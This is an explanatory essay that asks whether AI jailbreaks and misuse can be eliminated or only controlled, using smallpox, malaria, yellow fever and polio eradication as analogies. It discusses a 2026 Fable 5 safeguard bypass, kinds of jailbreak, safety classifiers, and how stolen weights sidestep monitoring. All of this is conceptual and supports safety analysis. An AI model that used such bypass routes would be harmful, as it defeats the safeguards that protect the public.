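# Can jailbreaks and AI misuse be eliminated or only kept at a managed level?

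## What it would mean to eliminate AI misuse

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, for example to write malware or run a fraud. Companies that offer AI models try to prevent it by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running filters alongside it, monitoring accounts and deciding who gets access. Some users find ways round these safeguards. In June 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic came into dispute over how much of this is tolerable, after officials learned of a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account that officials asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that it refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected perfect resistance to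 such bypasses "is not currently possible for any model provider", and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Public health officials have argued for more than a century over a similar choice: whether to try to get rid of a disease or only control it. They eradicated smallpox but failed to eradicate malaria and yellow fever. Those campaigns produced precise terms for the different meanings of "getting rid of" a disease, and a list of conditions under which it is realistic. Both are useful for AI, but only once it is clear what should be reduced to zero.

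### Jailbreaks, misuse and weights

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one or a few specific behaviours, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours with a single technique. It also describes minor jailbreaks, which do almost no damage. Developers often run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read the traffic to and from a model and block what looks harmful. As a margin of safety, they may set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. A minor jailbreak only gets an answer to a request within that margin. Eliminating all jailbreaks would therefore mean preventing even bypasses that help nobody do anything bad.

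Eliminating jailbreaks is a different goal from eliminating misuse. Much security work looks the same whether a hired tester or a criminal is doing it. In describing Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic says that the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A model often cannot determine this from text alone. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks the riskier tasks for everybody and allows many of the less risky ones, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. A criminal can therefore get help with a permitted task without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks also happen without misuse, as when researchers jailbreak models to report weaknesses, which Anthropic invites them to do through a dedicated programme.

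Rozenshtein notes that anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model independently. Most users of a hosted model instead send requests to the company's servers, where the classifiers and monitoring also run. Much of a model's safety can sit outside the weights. According to Anthropic, for example, Fable 5 shares one underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which the company released only to a small group of trusted partners. Someone who stole those weights would avoid the classifiers, account rules and logs, and could also alter the model's trained refusals, so they would not need a jailbreak.

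A company could stop every jailbreak and still see its models misused in other ways. It could also stop nearly all misuse on its own servers, then lose that control if someone stole a model. Anyone who claims that misuse "can be eliminated" therefore has to specify whether they mean jailbreaks, misuse on the company's servers, or all misuse, including that of stolen models.

### Five meanings of getting rid of a disease

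The vocabulary comes from the Dahlem Workshop, a March 1997 meeting on the science of eradication. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* summarises the workshop's conclusions and gives an example for each level except the last, which had none. The two right-hand columns below apply these levels to AI, treating a successful bypass or a piece of harmful help as the infection and the resulting damage as the disease.

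| Level | For a disease | Dowdle's example | For one AI company | For the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases fall to a locally acceptable level; efforts continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Harm from its models stays at a level that it and its regulators accept | The same, across all models |
| Elimination of disease | No illness in a defined area; efforts continue | Neonatal tetanus | Some people get harmful help, but no damage follows | No damage anywhere, while safeguards keep running |
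| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area; efforts continue | Measles, polio | Nobody gets harmful help from its models, while safeguards keep running | The same for every model, including copies on private machines |
| Eradication | Permanent worldwide zero; efforts can stop | Smallpox | Not possible for one company alone | Nobody misuses AI, and developers can switch the safeguards off |
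| Extinction | The agent exists nowhere, not even in a laboratory | None | Not possible for one company alone | No working technique and no model capable of serious harm survives, even in an archive |

A disease can be eliminated without eliminating the infection that causes it. The tetanus bacterium lives in soil, and nobody expects to remove it, but newborns stop dying of tetanus when health workers vaccinate mothers and keep births clean. Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 is somewhat similar. The company's statement describes an effort to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, with monitoring to catch and shut down the ones that work. This plan expects some jailbreaks, which correspond to infections, and tries to prevent the harm they could lead to, which corresponds to disease. An official who wants a model that nobody can jailbreak wants to eliminate infection for that product,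 which is a much more demanding goal.

Eradication differs from both because protective measures can stop afterwards. Smallpox vaccination could stop because no infected person remained to spread the disease. The AI equivalent would be every developer turning off its classifiers with no harm following. It is hard to find anyone who promises that. Even smallpox is not extinct, because the United States and Russia still hold stocks of the virus, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Disease Eradication* (2020) notes.

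The words have not always had these meanings, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they use them. Dowdle lists four older definitions of eradication. One required the extinction of the pathogen, so smallpox would not qualify. Another required only that transmission stop within a specified area, so a single country could "eradicate" a disease its neighbours still had. A company that says it has eliminated a jailbreak usually means something close to the latter, that the technique currently doesn't work on its own systems.

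### The conditions for reaching zero

Dowdle reports that in 1993 the International Task Force for Disease Eradication reviewed more than 80 diseases and judged only six eradicable. The Dahlem participants gave the most weight to three indicators of whether a disease can be eradicated.

1. An effective intervention exists that interrupts transmission.
2. Practical diagnostic tools can detect any level of infection that could lead to further spread.
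3. Humans are essential to the agent's life cycle: it has no other vertebrate host and does not multiply in the environment.

Each of these indicators depends partly on biology and partly on whether ordinary people can carry out the work in ordinary places. A vaccine may work well in a country with good clinics and fail elsewhere, so success in one region shows that the vaccine can work but does not make the disease a candidate for eradication. A test has to be accurate and simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories. The third indicator concerns reservoirs, places outside a campaign's reach where the agent survives and from which it returns. The American Society for Microbiology gives SARS as an example. Containment stopped its spread among people, but similar viruses live in bats, so the disease does not count as eradicated. Dowdle does not think a reservoir rules out eradication if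 some tool can reach it. He also warns that a disease that looks impossible to eradicate today may no longer look that way once research produces a better tool. The same caution applies to claims that jailbreaks are permanent.

A disease that meets the biological conditions can be eradicated, but whether to try is partly an economic decision, because the same money could go to controlling the disease, fighting other diseases or something outside health. Eradication is attractive because it permanently ends both the illness and the cost of fighting it, though Dowdle concedes that economists have no agreed way to value benefits so far in the future. Elimination has no such end point, so the effort and its drawbacks continue. In AI, those drawbacks include false positives, the harmless requests that safeguards block. A company that tightens its classifiers to bring misuse close to zero may block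 more of these requests, and would have to keep blocking them.

An eradication campaign can meet every other criterion and still fail for political reasons. Dowdle wanted commitment at the highest level from beginning to end, a strategy that had already worked in a trial area, and agreement among experts that the disease deserved the effort. He also noted that war can interrupt the work and that some countries may decline to follow the plan. Support can fade even when a campaign is succeeding. The American Society for Microbiology observes that as a disease retreats, the countries already free of it keep paying but see no further benefit, and some scale back. *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* sets out the task force's own criteria, which include whether eradication is necessary at all when control might be enough. Eliminating some kinds of AI misuse is probably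 unnecessary, but it is much harder to name a "locally acceptable level" of help with a weapon that could kill very many people.

Later writers put more weight on how visible a disease is. Lederberg, in *Summary and Assessment*, the opening chapter of a volume on viral disease eradication, notes that every person with smallpox had a characteristic rash, so a health worker could tell whether the virus was present in a district by looking. Rubella can pass with no rash or no symptoms at all, and the best laboratory tests for it were unsuited to field use. A campaign cannot contain silent cases, which are infections that spread or do harm without anyone noticing. *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research* likewise lists smallpox's "high symptomaticity" among the factors that made its eradication possible. Much AI misuse is hard to detect. A malicious request can read like a student's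 question, and a developer has no record of how a model is used on a private computer.

Lederberg's version of the Dahlem conditions also requires that infection or vaccination give lifelong immunity, which Dowdle's three indicators leave implicit. This condition helps account for resistance, a change in the target that makes a working defence fail. The smallpox vaccine kept working, while malaria campaigns have had to rely on what *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* calls "imperfect, impermanent tools". A safeguard that stops today's techniques may not stop next month's, because attackers can study it and try something else. On this condition AI looks closer to malaria than to smallpox, although how much closer depends on how expensive each new attempt becomes.

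### Why a disease can die out before everyone is protected

The conditions above would be hopeless if a campaign had to protect every last person. It does not, and the reason is arithmetic. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is with the basic reproduction number, R0. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, a paper on smallpox, defines it as the average number of new cases that one case causes when everybody is susceptible and nobody intervenes. Once some people are immune, part of the contacts that would have passed the disease on lead nowhere. The number of new cases per case is then

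R = R0 × (share of people still susceptible).

If a share p of the population is immune, the susceptible share is 1 − p, and R equals R0 × (1 − p). The disease declines when R is below 1. Solving for p gives the immunity threshold:

p > 1 − 1/R0.

Most estimates of R0 for smallpox lie between about 3.5 and 6, which puts the threshold between 71 and 83 percent. For measles, the usual range of 12 to 18 gives 92 to 94 percent, and Lederberg cites models that require 95. The threshold rises more slowly as R0 increases. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* calculates a threshold of 80 percent for an R0 of 5, 90 percent for 10 and 95 percent for 20. A disease four times as contagious therefore needs only 15 points more immunity, though those points are the hardest to gain.

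If a disease has an R0 of 5 and 84 percent of the population is immune, R is 5 × 0.16, or 0.8. A hundred cases lead to 80, then 64, then 51, and after twenty rounds about one case is left. Most of the unprotected 16 percent never encounter the disease, because the chains of infection end before reaching them. With only 60 percent immune, R would be 2, and the hundred cases would become 200, then 400.

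Vaccines fail in some people, which raises the coverage a campaign needs. The required coverage is the herd immunity threshold divided by the share of vaccinated people whom the vaccine protects. For measles with an R0 of 18, a vaccine that protected 90 percent of recipients would need coverage of 105 percent, so it could not eliminate measles even if everyone took it. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* gives 99.5 percent as the required coverage at that R0. The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. Where unvaccinated people live close together, measles can keep circulating even if the country's average coverage meets the requirement.

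Jailbreaks may have no such threshold. Widespread immunity protects people who aren't immune because an infection has to spread from host to host, and immune people break the chain. But a person with a harmful purpose can go directly to a vulnerable model. If 95 of 100 capable models resist every known technique, that person can still use one of the other five.

The comparison partly holds. Techniques spread when people publish and copy them, and a fix to a hosted model reaches all its users at once, which no vaccine can do. Copying could therefore have something like an R, and a fast response could push it below 1. But people also find new techniques independently. Suppose that ten people a month discover a working bypass this way, and that each bypass in use leads to 0.8 more the next month through copying. The number in use settles at 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50. If developers stopped all copying,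 there would still be ten new bypasses a month. An infection with R below 1 dies out because every case comes from an earlier one, but to reach zero bypasses, developers would also have to stop the independent discoveries. Anthropic expects more of these discoveries and thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

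## Smallpox: how one disease was driven to zero

In 1959 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to eradicate smallpox, a viral disease that could kill a third of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* estimates that the disease was then endemic, or constantly present, in 59 countries with about 60 percent of the world's population. The vote was unanimous, but *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending, notes that it brought little money. Countries ran their own campaigns, often with donated vaccine. By 1966 about 30 of them had stopped transmission, but smallpox persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa.

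That year the Assembly very narrowly approved $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme, which began in January 1967 and was meant to finish within ten years. Governments reported about 132,000 cases in 1967, according to *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner et al., 1988), WHO's official history. The true number was probably between 10 and 15 million, with 1.5 to 2 million deaths, so the official figures included only about one case in a hundred.

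Smallpox disappeared first from South America and from western and central Africa, then from Asia and finally from eastern Africa. The last person to catch it naturally was an unvaccinated hospital employee in Somalia, whose case health workers discovered on 26 October 1977. After two more years of searching, the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. WHO's *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication* (2010) puts the cost of the intensified programme at about $300 million, of which the endemic countries paid two-thirds.

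### What made smallpox a good candidate

Smallpox infected only humans, but programme staff were not sure of this in 1967. They made the search for an animal reservoir a research priority because animals could have reinfected people after every campaign. Monkeypox, a related animal virus, caused a similar illness in people. The British inquiry's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) counted about thirty known human infections and judged that monkeypox spread too poorly between people to establish itself.

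An animal host does not always prevent eradication, as Dowdle noted. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, also killed buffalo, yak and wild animals. But the cattle had owners, and veterinary services could vaccinate the herds. The Cattle Site's *OIE celebrates 10 years since eradicating rinderpest* credits mass vaccination of cattle with ending the disease. International agencies declared it eradicated in 2011, ten years after the last reported case. Rinderpest is not extinct either. According to the World Organisation for Animal Health, at least 15 laboratories still hold virus stocks, vaccines or samples, mainly to maintain a vaccine reserve.

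Smallpox was also easy to see. Villagers could usually diagnose it themselves, and search workers carried a photograph of the rash on a card and asked whether anyone had seen one like it. Schoolchildren were especially good informants. Patients became infectious only once they had the rash, so health workers could see who was spreading the disease. Shooter describes an exception, a form without a rash that was sometimes found in people with some immunity left from an old vaccination, and notes that even these patients could very occasionally infect others. But no one carried the virus for years while appearing healthy.

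Smallpox spread slowly enough for vaccination teams to catch up with it. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, patients usually infected very few people, nearly all through close face-to-face contact, and each new case took 10 to 12 days to incubate. Vaccination could still protect a person if given within about three days of exposure, so a team that arrived after a patient had fallen ill could save many of the patient's contacts.

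The vaccine suited poor countries with hot climates. Older liquid vaccine spoiled in the heat, but in the 1950s the English scientist Leslie Collier developed a way to make a stable freeze-dried form. Health workers were supposed to leave it unrefrigerated for no more than 30 days. They often exceeded that limit, but even after six to nine months at ambient temperature, the vaccine usually worked in at least 95 percent of people vaccinated for the first time. A two-pronged needle introduced during the campaign used a quarter as much vaccine as other methods, and according to *Smallpox Eradication*, an article on the African programme, almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes. Each vaccination cost developing countries about ten cents. Protection lasted long enough that nobody needed a second dose during the campaign, and the virus did not evolve to escape the vaccine.

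It is hard to tell how much these advantages mattered compared with good organisation, but one campaign targeted both smallpox and measles, which allows a comparison. The United States supported the campaign in 20 countries of western and central Africa, and by the end of 1972 its teams had given 153 million smallpox and 28 million measles vaccinations. *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the WHO history, dates the region's last smallpox case to May 1970. Measles in crowded cities fell by about half for only one year after a mass campaign, then returned to its earlier level.

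The same organisation eliminated smallpox but only briefly reduced measles, largely because the diseases differ. Babies are born with antibodies from their mothers, which protect them from measles but also stop the vaccine from working. In Africa many children caught measles soon after losing that protection, which left only a short period to vaccinate them, usually between 6 and 18 months of age. A team that visited every two or three years missed most of that period. Teams could have kept measles down in the cities by returning every six months, but the vaccine cost more than a dollar a dose, and no government in the region could afford such frequent visits.

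### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each population. The WHO history calls this figure arbitrary, a guess at what a well-run campaign could achieve, although it falls within the range of immunity thresholds implied by the usual estimates of smallpox's R0. In India, Indonesia and Pakistan, the disease continued to spread even though more than three-quarters of people already had some immunity from vaccination or past illness. Field studies in India found that vaccinators often revaccinated the people who were easiest to reach. According to the history, mass vaccination alone would probably have ended smallpox in South America and most of Africa, but not in the densely populated countries of Asia.

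The alternative came from a shortage of supplies in eastern Nigeria. In December 1966 the American epidemiologist William Foege and two colleagues were waiting for their vehicles when a missionary told them about smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak stopped after four weeks and 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases. The team contained both within three weeks by vaccinating household and village contacts. They had expected many more outbreaks, but nobody reported any others in the area.

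The team then concentrated on places with known cases. By the end of June 1967, transmission in eastern Nigeria appeared to have ended, although the programme had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, about 6 percent. Eastern Nigeria was probably easier than most places, because past outbreaks had normally arrived from the north and had not persisted in most of the region. Civil war also halted the work almost immediately, so nobody could keep checking for long that transmission had ended. Still, the team had contained three outbreaks among poorly vaccinated people, which contradicted the common belief that smallpox spread too fast for such simple measures to work.

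A small extension of the earlier formula shows why containment can work below the usual immunity threshold. Let s be the share of people still susceptible, f the share of cases that teams find, and c the share of further infections from each of those cases that they prevent. Then

R = R0 × s × (1 − f × c).

Suppose that R0 is 5 and half the population is immune. Without containment, R is 2.5 and the disease spreads. If teams find 80 percent of cases and prevent 80 percent of the infections each would have caused, R falls to 2.5 × 0.36, or 0.9, and the disease dies out. Vaccination alone would have to make more than 80 percent of the population immune.

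The same formula shows why silent cases matter. If half of all cases were silent and just as contagious as the others, R would still be 1.25 even if teams found all the other cases and prevented every infection from them. Teams that arrive late also prevent fewer infections. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, modelled the spread of smallpox in a susceptible population and found that vaccinating direct contacts could contain it if doctors diagnosed cases quickly. The modelled outbreaks varied widely in size and length, even when they were eventually contained.

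In 1968 Foege proposed giving priority to finding and containing outbreaks, and all the western and central African countries except Nigeria adopted the plan that July. Teams had found only 5 percent of known cases by actively searching in the first half of the year, but by November they were finding 68 percent this way. Reported cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September because teams were discovering outbreaks they would previously have missed, then fell steadily. Mass vaccination continued at a faster pace throughout, so the results do not show what containment would have achieved alone. In *Confronting emerging infections*, Foege (1998) admitted that "we didn't know how to eradicate smallpox" when the effort began.

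India needed a much more thorough version. In 1973 health workers began searching village by village, and later house by house, with more than 120,000 people taking part in each national search. When they found a suspected case, a separate team took over. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the WHO history, the procedure eventually worked like this:

1. The team isolated the patient at home and hired four guards, who worked in pairs around the clock and vaccinated every visitor.
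2. It mapped the village, numbered the houses and listed the residents before vaccinating them, because fewer people could then hide. Vaccinators stayed overnight to reach those who were away during the day.
3. Other workers searched for cases and vaccinated people within 8 to 10 kilometres, which could mean contacting 10,000 people or more.
4. Investigators asked where the patient had caught the disease and whom he or she had met since, then notified teams in those places.
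5. A vaccinator stayed until 28 days, later 42, had passed since the last case fell ill.

Supervisors measured whether containment worked by checking for new cases more than 20 days after it began. In India, such cases appeared in 25 to 30 percent of outbreaks in 1974 and in 5 percent in 1975.

Checking the searches was as important as carrying them out. After India's first national search, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90 percent of villages, but independent teams found that they had reached fewer than half. Some health units had also hidden cases because their superiors treated each one as evidence of a failed vaccination campaign. Programme staff responded by arranging independent checks after every search and paying cash rewards to people who reported a case. India's reward rose from 50 rupees to 1,000 at a time when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. In Somalia,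 reports from the public uncovered nearly half of the outbreaks in 1977.

### What stopping saved

Countries without smallpox had been paying for protection against it for decades. In 1968 the United States gave about 14 million vaccinations, although the disease was no longer endemic there. Of the people vaccinated, 8,024 needed medical attention for complications, 238 went to hospital and 9 died. Protection cost the country about $150 million that year, including quarantine checks and lost working time.

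*Smallpox and Its Eradication* estimates that the disease cost the world more than $1.35 billion in 1967. About $1 billion of this is lost economic output from deaths, extrapolated from Indian data, so the total is rough. Vaccination, patient care and protective measures alone cost about $420 million a year, more than the entire 13-year campaign. WHO puts the annual savings from eradication at over $1 billion. By one estimate in the book, the United States, the largest donor, recovers its entire contribution every 26 days.

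Governments could make these savings only if they believed the disease was gone. A country that stopped vaccinating too early would have left its children unprotected, so WHO sent independent commissions of scientists to look for missed cases. The commissions, which included sceptics, waited at least two years after the last known case before visiting formerly endemic areas. In total, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a report of a genuine case. Many people reported rashes, but none proved to be smallpox.

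The history warns against treating this result as a model. By its account, several countries came close to the opposite outcome, and unpredictable political events often decided between success and failure. It also considers smallpox to have had better prospects than any other disease then proposed for eradication.

### What eradication left behind

On 11 August 1978, ten months after the Somali case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer, fell ill in Birmingham, England. She worked one floor above a university laboratory that held smallpox virus. A doctor thought her rash was probably a reaction to a drug, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until 24 August. Indian villagers had recognised the disease from a photograph, but doctors in England no longer expected to see it. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught smallpox but recovered, and health officers stopped further spread by tracing,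 isolating and vaccinating contacts.

The laboratory appeared to be the source, but Shooter and his colleagues could not establish how the virus reached Parker. A court later dismissed a prosecution of the university. Five years before Parker's infection, an infection from a London laboratory had led to two deaths.

WHO now authorises only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in the Novosibirsk region of Russia. It inspects each every two years, and its inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction when they visited Atlanta in April and May 2026. Governments have debated for years whether to destroy the stocks. WHO's *Progress reports* record the case for keeping them. Member states said research on the virus had helped in emergencies caused by mpox (formerly called monkeypox), and they wanted work on treatments and vaccines to continue.

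Destroying both stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox could not return. In 2017 news emerged that David Evans's team at the University of Alberta had built from scratch the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* reported that the work cost about $100,000 plus labour. Evans said that nobody in the field was surprised and that he had warned WHO this was possible. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publishing the method made it easier to recreate smallpox and so bypass the strict controls on samples. Some virologists did not consider the work a major technical advance.

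Both sides' arguments hold even if nobody has a sample. A virus that no longer exists in nature can still be rebuilt from its genetic sequence, much as a copied set of model weights remains usable after a company withdraws the original. The end of vaccination also makes a return more dangerous. Inglesby points out that almost nobody is now immunised against smallpox and that a few countries hold most of the limited vaccine reserves.

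## Yellow fever, malaria, polio and Guinea worm: campaigns that failed or stalled

Smallpox is the only human disease that a campaign has eradicated. Health agencies have also tried to eradicate yellow fever, malaria, polio and Guinea worm. They gave up on eradicating yellow fever, and in most of the tropics they settled for controlling malaria. The polio and Guinea worm campaigns are still running, decades after they were supposed to finish. If AI misuse is more like malaria than smallpox, these campaigns are a better guide to it than the smallpox campaign.

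### Yellow fever and the forest monkeys

Yellow fever is a viral disease that can cause jaundice and bleeding, and about half of the patients who reach that stage die. In 1900 US Army doctors in Cuba confirmed that a mosquito spreads it. The mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, breeds in water jars and cisterns around houses, so a city can control it by covering, emptying or oiling those containers. Havana got rid of yellow fever this way within about a year.

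In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, adopted the goal of eradicating yellow fever. Its advisers reasoned that survivors are immune for life, so in a small town the virus soon runs out of people to infect. They believed it could persist only in large cities, where births and new arrivals kept supplying susceptible people. If teams cleared the mosquitoes from those cities, the advisers expected the disease to die out in the countryside without further work there.

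For more than a decade this seemed to work. Guayaquil in Ecuador, one of the worst centres, had its last case in 1919, and by the mid-1920s most known cases in the Americas were in north-eastern Brazil. Then in 1928 the disease broke out in Rio de Janeiro, which had been free of it for about twenty years. In 1932 Fred Soper, who ran the Foundation's work in Brazil, investigated an outbreak in a rural valley where nobody could find *Aedes aegypti*. Over the next few years researchers worked out that the virus circulates among forest monkeys, carried by mosquitoes that live in the treetops. People catch it when they enter or clear the forest, and an infected traveller can then start an outbreak in a city.

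Yellow fever could not be eradicated because monkeys also carried the virus, and nobody could vaccinate them or remove the treetop mosquitoes. The campaign's early successes were real, but they could not have revealed this problem, because urban cases would have fallen whether or not monkeys carried the virus.

Soper instead tried to eradicate the mosquito itself, *Aedes aegypti*, from the Americas. By the early 1960s, 18 mainland countries had eliminated it. Governments then cut back their programmes, and the mosquito returned to nearly all of those countries.

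Vaccination has had more lasting results. One dose of a vaccine introduced in 1937 protects most people for life, and Brazil has had no urban outbreak spread by *Aedes aegypti* since 1942. But each new generation has to be vaccinated. According to the American Society for Microbiology, vaccination brought Nigeria's cases to zero in 1996. Coverage then fell while the virus survived in monkeys. An outbreak began in September 2017, and Nigeria has had seasonal outbreaks ever since. In 2016 an epidemic in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo exhausted the emergency vaccine stockpile, and health workers in Kinshasa gave people a fifth of a dose to make the supply last. South American countries confirmed more than 200 human cases in 2025, up from 61 the year before.

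### Malaria and the selection of resistance

The World Health Assembly launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955. The disease comes from a parasite that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. The campaign relied mainly on the insecticide DDT, which teams sprayed on the inside walls of houses, and the drug chloroquine, which cured patients. Teams would spray for several years until the parasite had died out in people, then stop and watch for new cases. The plan left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where transmission was most intense.

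Spraying could reduce malaria transmission without killing every mosquito. The parasite must develop inside a mosquito for ten days or more before the mosquito can pass it on. A mosquito that survives each day with probability p survives ten days with probability p¹⁰. With a daily survival of 0.9, that chance is 35 percent. If DDT lowers daily survival to 0.7, the chance falls below 3 percent. This cuts the share of infected mosquitoes that live long enough to transmit malaria about twelvefold.

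Mosquito populations became resistant to DDT because resistant mosquitoes survived to breed, not because individual mosquitoes adapted. In any large population, a few insects carry genetic variants that protect them from an insecticide, for instance by helping them break it down. Suppose one mosquito in 100,000 is resistant and spraying kills 90 percent of the others before they reproduce. The ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes then rises tenfold each generation, and the two are equally common after five generations. Resistance spreads more slowly in real populations, because many mosquitoes never touch a sprayed wall and resistance can make an insect less fit in other ways.

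Entomologists had already found DDT-resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece in 1951. WHO officials treated this as a reason to hurry, hoping to finish the campaign before resistance spread. Farmers made that harder by spraying DDT on cotton and other crops, which selected for resistance in places it had not reached. Some mosquitoes also bit or rested outdoors, where indoor spraying could not affect them.

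Chloroquine selected for resistance among parasites in much the same way. A seriously ill patient can carry hundreds of billions of parasites, so some patient may carry even a very rare mutation. Low doses are particularly risky because they kill the most sensitive parasites and leave partly resistant ones to multiply. Some programmes, including ones in Brazil and Cambodia, added antimalarial drugs to table salt, which gave many people small, irregular doses. By about 1960, doctors were reporting that chloroquine failed in Colombia and near the Thai-Cambodian border. Resistant parasites reached East Africa in the late 1970s and spread across the continent during the 1980s.

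Money ran short before malaria was eradicated. The United States, which had supplied most of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. That year Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded 17 cases, and the government ended routine spraying. In 1969 it recorded more than half a million. India went from fewer than 100,000 reported cases in the early 1960s to more than 6 million in 1976. Resistance contributed to these epidemics, but so did the success of the earlier work. The mosquitoes had remained, and people lose their partial immunity to malaria when they are no longer infected regularly, so the population was more vulnerable when the parasite returned.

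In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria with the means available and recommended control for them instead. The eradication campaign had still helped to free most of Europe and several Caribbean islands of malaria, generally places with milder transmission and stronger health services. Individual countries have continued to eliminate the disease since then. Sri Lanka tried again and was certified malaria-free in 2016. According to Outlook India's *Drug Resistance Threatens Hard-Won Gains*, WHO certified Cabo Verde and Egypt in 2024, and Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste in 2025. The total is now 47 countries, and WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) adds that another 37 had fewer than 1,000 cases each in 2024.

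Control was poorly funded for the first thirty years. From about 2000, donors paid for insecticide-treated bed nets, rapid tests and new drugs on a much larger scale. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that malaria programmes have since averted 2.3 billion cases and 14 million deaths. These figures come from comparing recorded cases and deaths with a model of what would have happened without the programmes, and the report acknowledges that urbanisation and rising incomes probably helped too. It estimates that more than 170 million cases and 1 million deaths were averted in 2024 alone. Malaria still killed about 610,000 people that year, so by this estimate control prevented more than 60 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

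Progress has stalled, however. Gulf Times' *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024* reports that cases rose from 273 million in 2023 to 282 million in 2024, and that the rate of new infections was higher than in 2015. National figures can change quickly in either direction. In Burkina Faso, one of the ten worst-affected countries, allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025 cases fell by 32 percent, to about 7.3 million, and deaths by 44 percent, to just under 2,000. Namibia, which is aiming for elimination, had 122,612 confirmed cases and 122 deaths between January and early September 2026. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) describes an external review that found diagnosis and treatment were still strong but mosquito control was lagging. The previous spraying campaign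 reached about 40 percent of targeted households, well below the recommended 85 percent.

Resistance now threatens artemisinin, the basis of the standard malaria treatment. Doctors give it with a second drug because a parasite is unlikely to resist both. If one parasite in a billion resisted each drug, and the two traits were unrelated, one in a billion billion would resist both. Partial resistance to artemisinin weakens this protection because the parasites take longer to clear, leaving the partner drug to kill more of them alone. The partner drug usually still cures the patient, but resistance to it has more opportunity to emerge. In South-East Asia, resistance to partner drugs did emerge, and some combinations stopped working reliably.

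In Africa, where most malaria deaths occur, health authorities have confirmed partial drug resistance in Eritrea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda and suspect it in at least four other countries. UN News (2025) quotes a warning that "the red lights are flashing again" as resistant mutations multiply there. Most patients still recover on the current drugs. Newer tools also give health authorities more time. Nets with improved insecticide treatments now make up 84 percent of those distributed, WHO reports, and 25 countries are introducing malaria vaccines. Each of these tools will have to be replaced if the mosquito or the parasite adapts to it.

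### Polio and its silent carriers

When the World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, the virus was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly young children. Polio looked like a good candidate for eradication because it has no animal reservoir and a volunteer can give the oral vaccine as drops. Two of its three types have disappeared in the wild, type 2 in 1999 and type 3 in 2012. Wild type 1 virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

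The main difficulty is that only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Most infected people feel well or have a mild illness that could be anything, yet they pass on the virus in their faeces, where, as Lederberg notes, it can remain viable for six weeks or longer. If every infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, the probability that n infections occur without a single paralysed patient is

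(199/200)ⁿ.

If 1 in 200 polio infections causes paralysis, the chance that 100 infections produce no paralysis is 61 percent, and for 600 infections it is still 5 percent. The virus can therefore spread through several villages before anyone has a reason to look for it. It can spread further in a partly vaccinated population, because vaccinated children rarely become paralysed but can still carry the virus in the gut.

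The smallpox method of finding each patient and vaccinating the surrounding people cannot work well under these conditions, because by the time a child is paralysed, the virus has usually spread to others. Polio teams instead vaccinate every young child in a region several times and test sewage for virus that doctors would miss. WHO EMRO's *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026) lists 52 wild polio cases and 741 positive environmental samples for 2025. Pakistan accounted for 31 of the cases and 651 of the samples. The number of positive samples depends on how often and where teams test, so it cannot show how many people carried the virus. Still, the 31 cases alone would have given a very misleading picture of how widespread the virus was in Pakistan.

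An earlier campaign against yaws, a bacterial skin disease, also failed because of hidden infections. Penicillin cut cases by about 95 percent between 1952 and 1964, but teams left many people with symptomless infections untreated, so the disease came back.

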